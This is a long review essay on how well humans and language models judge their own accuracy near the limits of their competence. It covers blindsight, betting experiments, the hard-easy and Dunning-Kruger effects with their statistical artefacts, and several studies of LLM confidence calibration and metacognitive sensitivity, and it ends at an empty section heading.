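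Monitoring would fail much more seriously if people could use a stimulus without knowing that they had perceived anything. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex seem to do this, a condition called blindsight. They say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when they have to guess about objects shown there, they do better than chance.

Many researchers believe that healthy people do something similar with faint stimuli. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) reports a survey of people in the field, in which 94% believed in subliminal processing but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated discrimination below the threshold of awareness.

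The usual evidence is that people discriminate better than chance on trials where they report having seen nothing. But "I didn't see it" may only mean that the stimulus fell short of a person's own standard for "seen". Suppose an observer at the 75% threshold says "seen" only when the evidence is at least 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. This observer calls 78% of the gratings unseen and still judges the tilt of 70% of those correctly. Both responses in this example rely on the same evidence, and the strict cut-off for "seen" produces the result without any unconscious perception.

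Peters and Lau designed an experiment that does not use a cut-off. On each trial, a person saw two brief displays of visual noise, one after the other. In one display, a grating appeared for a few hundredths of a second, with noise patterns before and after it to make it hard to see. The other display had no grating. The person judged the tilt in both displays and bet on the judgement they trusted more. Nine people each completed 2,600 trials at up to 13 levels of contrast. They did not know that one display always lacked a grating.

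Peters and Lau found that as soon as the contrast was high enough for people to judge a grating's tilt better than chance, they also bet on the display with the grating more often than on the blank one. If people could discriminate the grating without any awareness of it, there should have been contrasts at which they judged the tilt better than chance but bet on the two displays equally often.

But when participants judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the display with the grating only 68.6% of the time on average, with individual results between 62% and 75%. An ideal observer that Peters and Lau simulated showed a similar gap, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that awareness lags behind performance. Judging the tilt involves the noise in only one display, but placing the bet requires comparing two, and the noise in the blank one sometimes looks like a clearly tilted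 grating.

Three of the nine people also took part in a second version, in which they knew that one display was blank, judged both tilts before betting, and learned whether each bet was a good one. Their results were much the same. In a separate control study, people chose the display that looked more visible instead of betting on their answers, and they also succeeded as soon as they could judge the tilt.

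The experiment is better at ruling out a large gap between performance and awareness than a small one. Peters and Lau added noise to the bets of a simulated ideal observer to see whether a less self-aware observer would match people better. Without added noise, the model explained 56.5% of the variation in people's data. With increasing amounts of noise, it explained 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9%. The overall decline was statistically significant, but the first drop was only 0.2 percentage points, and in three of the 12 sets of results the version with the least added noise fitted slightly better than the ideal observer.

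The bet also measures something narrower than a confidence rating does. It shows that a faint grating seems different from no grating, but it doesn't show whether people can tell their right judgements of a faint grating from their wrong ones. Peters and Lau did find that people judged the tilt more accurately on trials where they bet on the display with the grating. But someone could place every bet correctly and still have an AUROC2 close to 0.5 for their judgements at any one contrast.

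Critics can also question whether a bet measures awareness, since somebody might bet well on a hunch without seeing anything, much as the people in *Blind Insight* had informative confidence in answers that were no better than chance. Peters and Lau accept this possibility but count a hunch that tracks the stimulus as a form of awareness. Their control study on visibility answers the objection better, because they asked people directly about appearance. People's confidence can also fail to reflect what they do experience. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), people categorised lines while the researchers biased their decisions in different ways, and the central finding was that confidence was not a reliable sign of what people experienced.

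Blindsight remains the best evidence for discrimination without awareness, although these patients too may have faint experiences that fall below their cut-off for what counts as seeing. Even if they experience nothing, they have brain damage, so their condition does not show what happens when an intact visual system receives a weak signal. Peters and Lau suggest testing for blindsight with paired displays like theirs. Their experiment measured only direct judgements, so it has less bearing on subliminal priming, in which a stimulus that people cannot report speeds up a later response.

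### Gradual or all-or-none

In the two-curve model, experience near the threshold is a matter of degree. But each faint stimulus may instead be either fully visible or invisible, and the threshold may be the strength at which each happens about equally often. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene found evidence for this in 2007. They flashed a digit, followed it with a mask after a short delay that varied from trial to trial, and asked people to rate how visible the digit had been. At intermediate delays, the ratings clustered near the bottom and top of the scale, with few in between.

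Ratings can form two clusters even without two kinds of experience, however. Suppose that people rate visibility by how likely they think it is that a digit appeared, and that the evidence for this, measured as the logarithm of the odds, follows a single bell curve centred on even odds. If that curve has a standard deviation of 3, about 23% of the ratings will fall in the lowest tenth of the scale and another 23% in the highest tenth, but only 5% in the middle tenth. The clusters appear even though the evidence varies smoothly, because large changes in the odds barely change a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

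Whether perception is all-or-none or gradual matters for self-monitoring because an all-or-none observer could tell its correct answers from its errors much better. If such an observer sees half the stimuli perfectly and guesses at the rest, it is right 75% of the time and can reach an AUROC2 of 0.83, the limit for that success rate, compared with 0.71 when the evidence is gradual. In the experiments that Guggenmos analysed, people were typically right about 75% of the time and had an M-ratio of about 0.8, which corresponds to an AUROC2 of roughly 0.67. If perception near the threshold were all-or-none, people's monitoring of it would therefore have to be surprisingly poor, though people might see in an all-or-none way and fail to use this in their confidence ratings. Masked digits may also differ from the gratings and dots used in most of these experiments.

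Studies of humans firmly support the claim that metacognitive sensitivity is low near the threshold, and the weakness of the sensory signal is enough to explain most of this. It is unsettled whether monitoring also fails in a way specific to the threshold, because the measures that could detect such a failure are least reliable there. Settling this would require testing the same people at several fixed levels of difficulty, including one near 60% correct, with well over 1,000 trials at the hardest level.

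## Whether people and models misjudge themselves at the edge of competence

When evidence is weak, people who answer hard questions often lower their confidence less than an ideal observer would. This bias is a failure of calibration, not of metacognitive sensitivity. Most research on knowledge and skill measures the bias, calculated as average confidence minus the share of right answers.

### The hard-easy effect

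Researchers usually study overconfidence with two-choice questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, give the example of whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. People choose an answer and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarised the usual results: people were right about 60% of the time when they reported 70% confidence, and about 75% of the time when they reported 90%. They were willing to bet money on the answers they called certain, about 20% of which were wrong.

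Whether people are overconfident or underconfident depends on difficulty, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. In a two-choice task, 75% correct is also the threshold, so the average bias should be close to zero there, and overconfidence should grow as people approach chance.

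### How noise can produce the effect

Juslin and colleagues point out that 75% is also the midpoint of a scale that runs from 50% to 100%. Suppose people's private confidence is perfectly calibrated, but they make random errors when they turn it into a number. At the top of the scale an error can only lower the rating, and at the bottom it can only raise it. People will then look underconfident on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones. In the extreme case, if people picked numbers at random, their ratings would average 75% whatever the difficulty, and the crossover would come at exactly 75% correct.

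The choice of questions adds another artefact. Suppose someone's true accuracy is 75% in both geography and history, and they report 75% confidence in both. If the geography test happens to be easy and the history test hard, they may score 80% in geography and look 5 points underconfident, but score 70% in history and look 5 points overconfident. Because bias is confidence minus accuracy, any chance error in measured accuracy produces an opposite error in the bias.

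Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own laboratory's data for both artefacts. Before the correction, the bias fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After the correction, it fell by 2 points for the same rise, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also reviewed 130 sets of results from two-choice tests of general knowledge. In 35 of these, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all countries. In the other 95, the researchers had selected the questions in some other way or had not explained how they chose them. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% of the random questions right and 64% of the others. Overconfidence was therefore about 1 percentage point in the first group and 9 in the second.

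Juslin and colleagues think that quiz writers favour surprising facts, for which a normally reliable hunch gives the wrong answer. Difficulty explains part of the gap in overconfidence between selected and random questions. When they compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. So people seem somewhat overconfident on hard questions, but much less than the early experiments suggested. The corrected figures are based on only 17 sets of results, all from one laboratory.

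### The Dunning-Kruger effect and regression

The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns differences between people, unlike the hard-easy effect, which concerns differences between tasks. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, tested people on humour, grammar and logic. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that the lack of knowledge that causes unskilled people's mistakes also keeps them from noticing those mistakes. For example, recognising a grammatical sentence takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

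Critics reply that the same graph can arise when everyone has equal insight. Suppose that self-estimates correlate only 0.3 with actual scores, that both are equally spread out, and that everybody adds 15 points out of optimism. The expected guess is then

guess = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

| Quarter | Average percentile | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 54 | +41 |
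| Second | 37.5 | 61 | +24 |
| Third | 62.5 | 69 | +6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76 | −11 |

The bottom quarter's error is almost four times as large as the top quarter's, although the same formula and imprecision apply to everyone. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Scientific American discusses results in which the lowest scorers guessed that they had beaten 62% of the others and the highest scorers 68%. The formula reproduces both figures if we replace 0.3 with 0.08. On that reading, hardly anyone knew where they stood, and the low scorers made larger errors because their actual ranks were further from the common guess.

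The ends of the scale also contribute to the Dunning–Kruger effect, because someone in last place can err only by guessing too high, and someone in first place only by guessing too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) build this into their model in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

The objection shows that the graph doesn't prove a difference in insight, but there could still be one. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of Kruger and Dunning's own experiments, along with later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues, as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. In one experiment, low scorers saw other people's answers and still did not lower their opinion of their own. In the other, a short lesson in logic led low scorers to lower their estimates of how they had done on a test they had already taken. Regression alone gives no reason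 to expect this effect.

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated two of the original Dunning–Kruger studies with about 4,000 people. They showed that the effect could come from people's prior beliefs about their ability, from low scorers being worse at judging their answers, or from both.

Low scorers might overestimate themselves because they judge their own answers less accurately than high scorers do, or because everyone misjudges answers at the same rate, and these explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose everyone misjudges one answer in five, taking right answers for wrong and wrong ones for right. Someone with 5 right answers out of 20 accepts 4 of those and 3 of the 15 wrong ones, and so reports a score of 7. Someone with 15 right answers accepts 12 of them and 1 wrong one, and reports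 13. The low scorer overestimates and the high scorer underestimates, even though they judge their answers equally well. If the low scorer instead misjudges two answers in five, the reported score rises to 9, a larger error in the same direction. Jansen and colleagues conclude that low scorers are in fact less sensitive to evidence about their own performance.

### Insight measured answer by answer

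A single guess about one's rank may be right by luck, so it is a poor measure of insight. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 university students and graduates puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern from two options. The researchers measured skill on 48 puzzles, then used 90 others to measure performance, confidence in each answer and the error in people's overall estimates.

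Using two separate sets of puzzles removes one source of regression to the mean. People's ranks on the two sets correlated at 0.75, so those who averaged the 12.5th percentile on the first set should average about the 22nd on the second, because some of them had been unlucky on the first. If the researchers had used one set for everything, people in this group who knew their true skill perfectly would still have seemed to overestimate themselves by nearly 10 points.

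The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared despite this precaution, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and the error in people's estimates of their rank. People who did worse at the puzzles had lower metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′), but their M-ratios were no lower, so they used as large a share of the evidence they had when judging their answers. This may be compatible with Jansen and colleagues' findings, since even an ideal observer judges its answers badly when it has little evidence.

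Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. Confidence in wrong answers was low at every skill level, but skilled people were much more confident in their right answers than unskilled people were. McIntosh and colleagues describe the poor performers as "appropriately humble", but the confidence scale ran from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"), and no rating on it is correct for someone who is right 60% of the time. So the ratings show that poor performers were less sure of themselves than others, but not whether they were still overconfident.

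The M-ratio result is more informative, although the ratio is unstable at low d′, and the researchers had to remove six extreme values, all from weaker performers. The sample also had a narrower range of ability than the general public. In an earlier experiment on pointing and remembering positions, the same researchers did find that poor performers had poorer insight, but this contributed little to their overestimates. The dual burden may therefore exist for some skills without being the main cause of the famous graph.

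### Beginners and people of middling knowledge

Among people who take the same test, those with the lowest scores usually overestimate themselves the most. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a study of a reasoning test that invites intuitive mistakes, calls this a consistent pattern. The table above shows the same order, so we cannot use the pattern to identify who lacks insight. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) found little sign of it when people assessed their own creativity.

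Some studies suggest that overconfidence peaks later, among people who have learned a little. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Sanchez and Dunning indicating that people with intermediate knowledge may be the most overconfident. In *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* (2022), students' confidence rose after a single course unit by about half a standard deviation on questions they answered correctly and by 0.41 standard deviations on questions they got wrong.

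A little knowledge can reduce accuracy. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), participants with brief knowledge of the subject were about nine percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses than either those with none or those with more. The researchers had predicted that the group with brief knowledge would be the most overconfident. To be as well calibrated as people who had learned nothing, this group would have needed to be nine points less confident than they were.

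In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), confidence rose faster than performance. Average confidence was more than 50 out of 100 among people who judged 3 of 12 statistical claims correctly and reached 80 among those who judged 7 correctly.

But people in training are not always overconfident. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026), trainee anaesthetists answered 81% of the questions correctly but marked only 64% of their answers as confident. They were right on 91% of the answers they marked and 63% of the others. The researchers call this underconfidence, which the hard-easy effect predicts on an easy test. However, the trainees gave yes-or-no marks rather than probabilities, and someone who marks an answer only when at least 90% sure will often mark fewer answers than they get right, even if they judge their own accuracy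 well.

On the evidence so far, people with low skill overestimate themselves most on average, as they have the most room to do so. Confident mistakes may be most common slightly later. Beginners often know they are guessing, but after a few lessons they can think of a plausible answer and may not yet be able to check it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first lesson to expertise, using questions of known difficulty at each stage.

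### Life-expectancy questions for language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. GPT-4o, for example, got 36% of a set of logic puzzles right and 93% of a set of reading questions, but its average confidence was higher on the logic puzzles (86%) than on the reading questions (79%).

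Logic and reading differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers also wrote a test in which only difficulty changes. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age, such as 25. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states how likely the guess is to be correct within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% when it had to be within 20 years, where the true probability was 92.0%.

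In this design, the researchers calculate accuracy from the tables instead of counting right answers, so questions that happen to be easy or hard don't distort the result. The design also separates confidence from skill at the task. Nobody can predict an unknown person's death exactly, and the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. All but one of the models scored between 53% and 55%, so those models chose nearly the best ages and differed mainly in how confident they said they were.

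Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rises as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it hardly falls. They also looked for signs that a model had memorised the life tables.

| Model | Type | Hard-easy slope | Answers with strong signs of memorised tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.05 | 71.5% |
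| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.60 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 1.00 | 0% |

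The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for chat models. When the true chance of success dropped by 10 points, reasoning models lowered their confidence by about 8 points and chat models by about 3. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence on average and barely changed it with difficulty, although every question stated how close the guess had to be.

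Gemini 2.5 Flash may be misclassified as a chat model. It solved 97% of the logic puzzles, matching the best reasoning models, while the other chat models solved 29% to 38%. Without it, the average for chat models would be 0.84.

Memorised tables probably helped some of the reasoning models, since a model that recalls the figures can calculate its chance of success. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of only 0.18, although just 8% of its answers showed even weak signs of a memorised table. When the researchers excluded answers with such signs, the averages hardly changed, at 0.20 and 0.73. But this left only 35 to 45 answers each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's slope rose to 0.41.

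### When people and models become less sure

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared models with people on the same 2,000 yes-or-no questions. A program generated the questions by combining facts from a database, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The 545 people in the main comparison answered ten questions each and could earn more by reporting their confidence honestly.

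| | Right answers | Average confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 20 points | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 6 points | 2.65 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 5 points | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 11 points | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 8 points | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 4 points | 1.49 |

The slope is how many points accuracy falls for each one-point fall in confidence. When people were certain, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as in the experiments that Koriat and colleagues summarised 45 years earlier. When they reported 50% confidence, they were right 54% of the time, so their overconfidence disappeared as they became less sure. GPT-4o was right about 84% of the time when it reported 100% confidence but only about 58% of the time when it reported 90%, so its overconfidence doubled from about 16 points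 to 32.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect. They suggest that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data, whereas a person asked about a Roman emperor may remember that they know little Roman history.

A compressed confidence scale is a simpler explanation. A model could estimate exactly how likely each of its answers is to be right, from 50% to 100%, but squeeze this range into reports between 90% and 100%. It would report 90% for a pure guess, 95% for an answer with a 75% chance of being right and 100% for a certainty. Its overconfidence would be 40 points at the bottom of the scale and zero at the top, and its accuracy would rise 5 points for each point of reported confidence (a slope of 5), even though its underlying estimates were exact.

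The figures for the two strongest models fit this explanation. Most of their difference from people disappears if we measure drops in confidence against the spread of each one's own ratings. A drop of one standard deviation goes with a fall in accuracy of about 11 points for people, 15 for GPT-4o and 13 for o1. Confidence also accounts for 5% of the variation in whether answers are right for people, 9% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. This comparison is a little unfair to people, because the 545 individuals use the scale differently and pooling their ratings blurs the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Still, the steep slopes are no evidence that these models lose insight as they become less sure.

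Llama 3.2 also gave ratings within a narrow range, but they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in its accuracy. A narrow range doesn't make a model better calibrated. GPT-3.5 was about as confident as o1 but got less than half as many answers right. It answered 35% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

A second experiment shows how a compressed scale can mislead users. People answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing a model's. When the model's confidence was below 90%, it was right only about half the time, so "85%", which sounds fairly sure to most readers, meant little more than a guess. Seeing answers in this range did not make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 if they also saw the model's stated confidence.

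Xu and colleagues also found that models' confidence changes too little with difficulty. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions at school, university and expert level. Their finding that the models' confidence changes less than people's is only approximate, because the human data were older and came from different questions.

Asking for confidence separately from the answers improved calibration on the hardest questions. In one condition, a model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only estimated how many it could answer, and answered them in a separate request. On expert chemistry, this cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 31 points to 16. Part of the gain seems to come from generally lower confidence, because on university biology, where Llama 3 got 90% right, the same change raised its error from 5 points to 17.

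### A study of programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Mistral 7B, Phi-3, Phi-4 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek. According to the paper, weaker models overestimate themselves more, and all six overestimate themselves more in rare languages such as COBOL and Ceylon.

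The paper's main correlations do not support this claim. If overestimation is greatest where performance is worst, the two should correlate negatively, but the paper reports a correlation of +0.775. It also states that overestimation is higher for models and languages with better performance, which is the opposite of its headline claim.

The measure of overestimation is also unusual. For the correlations, the researchers took the confidence that a model stated for each answer and subtracted a "relative" confidence rather than actual performance. They obtained the relative confidence by asking the model which of two questions it was more confident of answering. These comparisons rank the questions but do not show how many the model expects to get right. The ranking could be the same whether the model expects to get all of them right or none. The difference between the two kinds of confidence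 is therefore not a measure of overconfidence.

The paper reports the same correlations and significance levels for its comparison of languages and its comparison of models. The model figures are probably copied from the language figures, because a correlation of 0.775 is highly significant across 37 languages but would have a p-value of about 0.07 across six models.

The paper's graphs compare stated confidence with accuracy and show larger gaps for weaker models and for languages in which the models do badly. These gaps may well reflect a real hard-easy effect, but a model whose confidence barely varies would produce them too. The correlations add no evidence that lack of skill impairs a model's self-assessment.

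### Separating a statistical cause from a psychological one

The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and many are from 2024 or earlier, so their numbers are not good estimates for the models of late 2026. Several of the tests would also no longer be at the edge of a strong model's competence. By 2025, o3 already solved 97% of the logic puzzles on which GPT-4o had failed. The hardest life-expectancy questions, however, stay hard because skill cannot reveal when a stranger will die, although later models may have memorised more of the tables.

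People and models both show the hard-easy pattern, but the causes may differ. Michael and colleagues explain it in both cases by confidence that adjusts only partly to difficulty, which would produce the pattern in any reasoner. A more specific, psychological cause in people might be a flattering belief about their own ability. The nearest equivalent in a model might be a habit of sounding sure, learned from human writing or from users who preferred confident answers.

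One way to separate real insensitivity from statistical artefacts is to remove the artefacts and see what is left. In Juslin and colleagues' data, correction reduced the human slope from 0.63 to 0.20, ignoring the sign. Most chat models in the life-expectancy test had slopes between 0.6 and 1, even though its design had already ruled out lucky or unlucky samples of questions. Random error in the ratings cannot easily explain these slopes either, because a model that reports about 80% for every question is consistent, even though it is badly wrong. The tasks and scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but the insensitivity of the older chat models looks real, while much of the human effect may come from how researchers measured it.

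Researchers can also ask a model the same question in many wordings and average its ratings. Averaging should shrink a bias that comes from random error, but not one that comes from a fixed habit. This method works better on models than on people, who remember their earlier answers. Repeating the identical question is less useful, because a model may give nearly the same response each time. When Sun and colleagues repeated their test five times, fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each round.

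Changing the answer scale can also test whether ratings simply drift towards the middle of the scale. If they do, the point where overconfidence turns into underconfidence should be near 75% on a scale from 50% to 100%, and near 50% on a scale from 0% to 100%. The life-expectancy test used the 0% to 100% scale, and a straight line between the models' results on its hardest and easiest questions puts that point at about 66%. These models therefore seem to have tended towards high confidence in general, as well as responding weakly to difficulty.

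The most direct evidence that noise is not the only cause of these misjudgments comes from Xu and colleagues, who told models to answer the same questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models' confidence followed the stereotype, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Random error would not produce this pattern, which fits the view that models imitate what people write about themselves. The result does not show that imitation also causes the hard-easy effect. Testing that would require tasks that people find easy and models find hard, such as counting the letters in long words. Sun and colleagues found that people's and models' confidence in the same questions correlated at only 0.08. This is some evidence against simple copying, though only a few people rated each question.

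Changing skill itself would be the decisive test of the dual-burden account. Researchers could train copies of one model to different levels of skill in a programming language and measure how well each copy's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The statistical account predicts that this separation will improve with skill only as much as an ideal observer's would, while the dual-burden account predicts a larger improvement.

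## How much of the available evidence a model's confidence uses

A model's confidence is easiest to compare with an ideal observer's on tasks with two possible answers, where d′ and meta-d′ both have a clear meaning. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the other two.

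| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Tone | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Tone | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
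| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All the M-ratios lie between 0.65 and 0.90, so the models' confidence used most of the available evidence. People typically score about 0.8 in perception experiments, which puts these models in the human range.

Ranking the models by AUROC2 alone would be misleading. DeepSeek's confidence on the tone task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better only because the tone task is easier. Similarly, GPT-5's AUROC2 drops from 0.87 on the tone task to 0.73 on the speech-or-writing task, while its M-ratio stays about the same.

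The M-ratio can also hide a loss of information. On the missing-word task, Mistral's meta-d′ is 0.86. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.86 could reach an AUROC2 of about 0.64, but Mistral's is only 0.55, probably because it used essentially two of the five ratings. Meta-d′ estimates the quality of the signal behind the ratings and corrects for a coarse scale. A user sees only the ratings and so gets less information than the M-ratio suggests.

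The hardest conditions in the table are close to the threshold, since a d′ of 1.24 corresponds to about 73% correct. DeepSeek's M-ratio was no lower in these conditions than on the easier tasks, and GPT-5's did not differ significantly between tasks. Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69 as its d′ fell, whereas the human M-ratio, if anything, rises slightly on harder trials. But the three tasks differ in type as well as difficulty, so Mistral may simply be worse at judging its answers about missing words.

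### Open-ended questions and a scoring error

Cacioli used open-ended questions instead. He asked four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, which produced 224,000 answers. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in each answer.

Computing an M-ratio from such answers anyway gives a value close to 1, because d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. The small remaining differences between Cacioli's models mostly reflected how widely confidence varied among right answers compared with wrong ones.

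The measure he uses instead is the fraction of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Unlike the M-ratio, it does not adjust for task difficulty. In a two-choice task, an ideal observer's confidence removes about 19% of the uncertainty when d′ is 2 but only 6% when d′ is 1. In a threshold study, this measure would therefore fall steeply near the threshold even if the model's confidence used all of its evidence.

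Cacioli's results also depend heavily on marking the answers correctly. An earlier version of his paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model the least. He later found that the scoring program often rejected right answers when the model put them inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The table gives his results for one of the two question sets before and after the correction.

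| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Uncertainty removed before | Uncertainty removed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 43% | 48% | 29% | 30% |
| Mistral | 43% | 56% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54% | 58% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 | 60% | 63% | 14% | 15% |

Mistral dropped from first to third, and the perfect inverse ranking disappeared. On the second question set, accuracy was no longer related to how informative the models' confidence was. The survey by Liu and colleagues still relies on the paper's original M-ratios, which Cacioli has withdrawn.

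Random marking errors normally make confidence look less informative, but these errors made Mistral's confidence look more informative. Mistral must therefore have tended to have low confidence in the correct answers that the program rejected. Perhaps longer answers had lower average probabilities, in which case Mistral's confidence partly predicted which correct answers the program would reject.

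Even random marking errors could distort a threshold study, because they lower the measured score most on easy questions. Suppose a marking program wrongly rejects one right answer in five. If a model is right 95% of the time, the program rejects 19 right answers out of every 100, alongside only 5 real errors, and an AUROC2 of 0.90 would appear as 0.58. If the model is right 50% of the time, the program rejects 10 right answers alongside 50 real errors, and an AUROC2 of 0.75 would appear as 0.71. The model would then appear to judge itself better on hard questions, when the opposite is true. Two-choice tasks avoid this problem because a program can mark them exactly. Cacioli's corrected scores are still imperfect, since about 18% of the answers that the new program rejects are right.

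One result that survived the correction was that all four models became less accurate as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, but for three of them confidence stayed about as informative as before. Raising the temperature differs from making a grating fainter because it makes the choice of words more random without reducing the information the model has.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

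Servajean and Servajean used the confidence that models stated, while Cacioli used token probabilities, and the two measures can differ for the same answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared them in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without first reasoning at length. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC2 between 0.62 and 0.80. The AUROC2 was only 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in words, such as "almost certain", and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number.

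In a later step, Kumaran showed each model its answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence a model stated in words predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 on the same scale. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

If a model answers whenever its estimate of correctness is high enough, that estimate will predict the decision to answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Stated confidence could therefore show this pattern even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder barely predicted whether the answer was right, but it still predicted whether the model would keep it. He concludes that stated confidence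 mainly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce confidence ratings in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found that the model assesses its answer while processing it and stores the assessment at the line break that follows, before it reads the request for a rating. When they copied the internal activity at that line break from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Interfering with the next position had no such effect.

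The stored assessment also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a richer evaluation of the answer, similar to the second-order model of human confidence, in which people rate an answer using a separate sample of evidence. But additional information helps only if it is about correctness. A model's rating might also reflect how familiar the topic is or how complete the answer sounds, which could make it less informative about whether the answer is right, even though it draws on more information.

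If so, a model's M-ratio may fall below 1 because its confidence rating fairly accurately reflects something other than its chance of being right. Researchers who study humans seldom consider this possibility. The usual explanation is that evidence gets lost or picks up noise before the rating.

### Whether models act on their confidence

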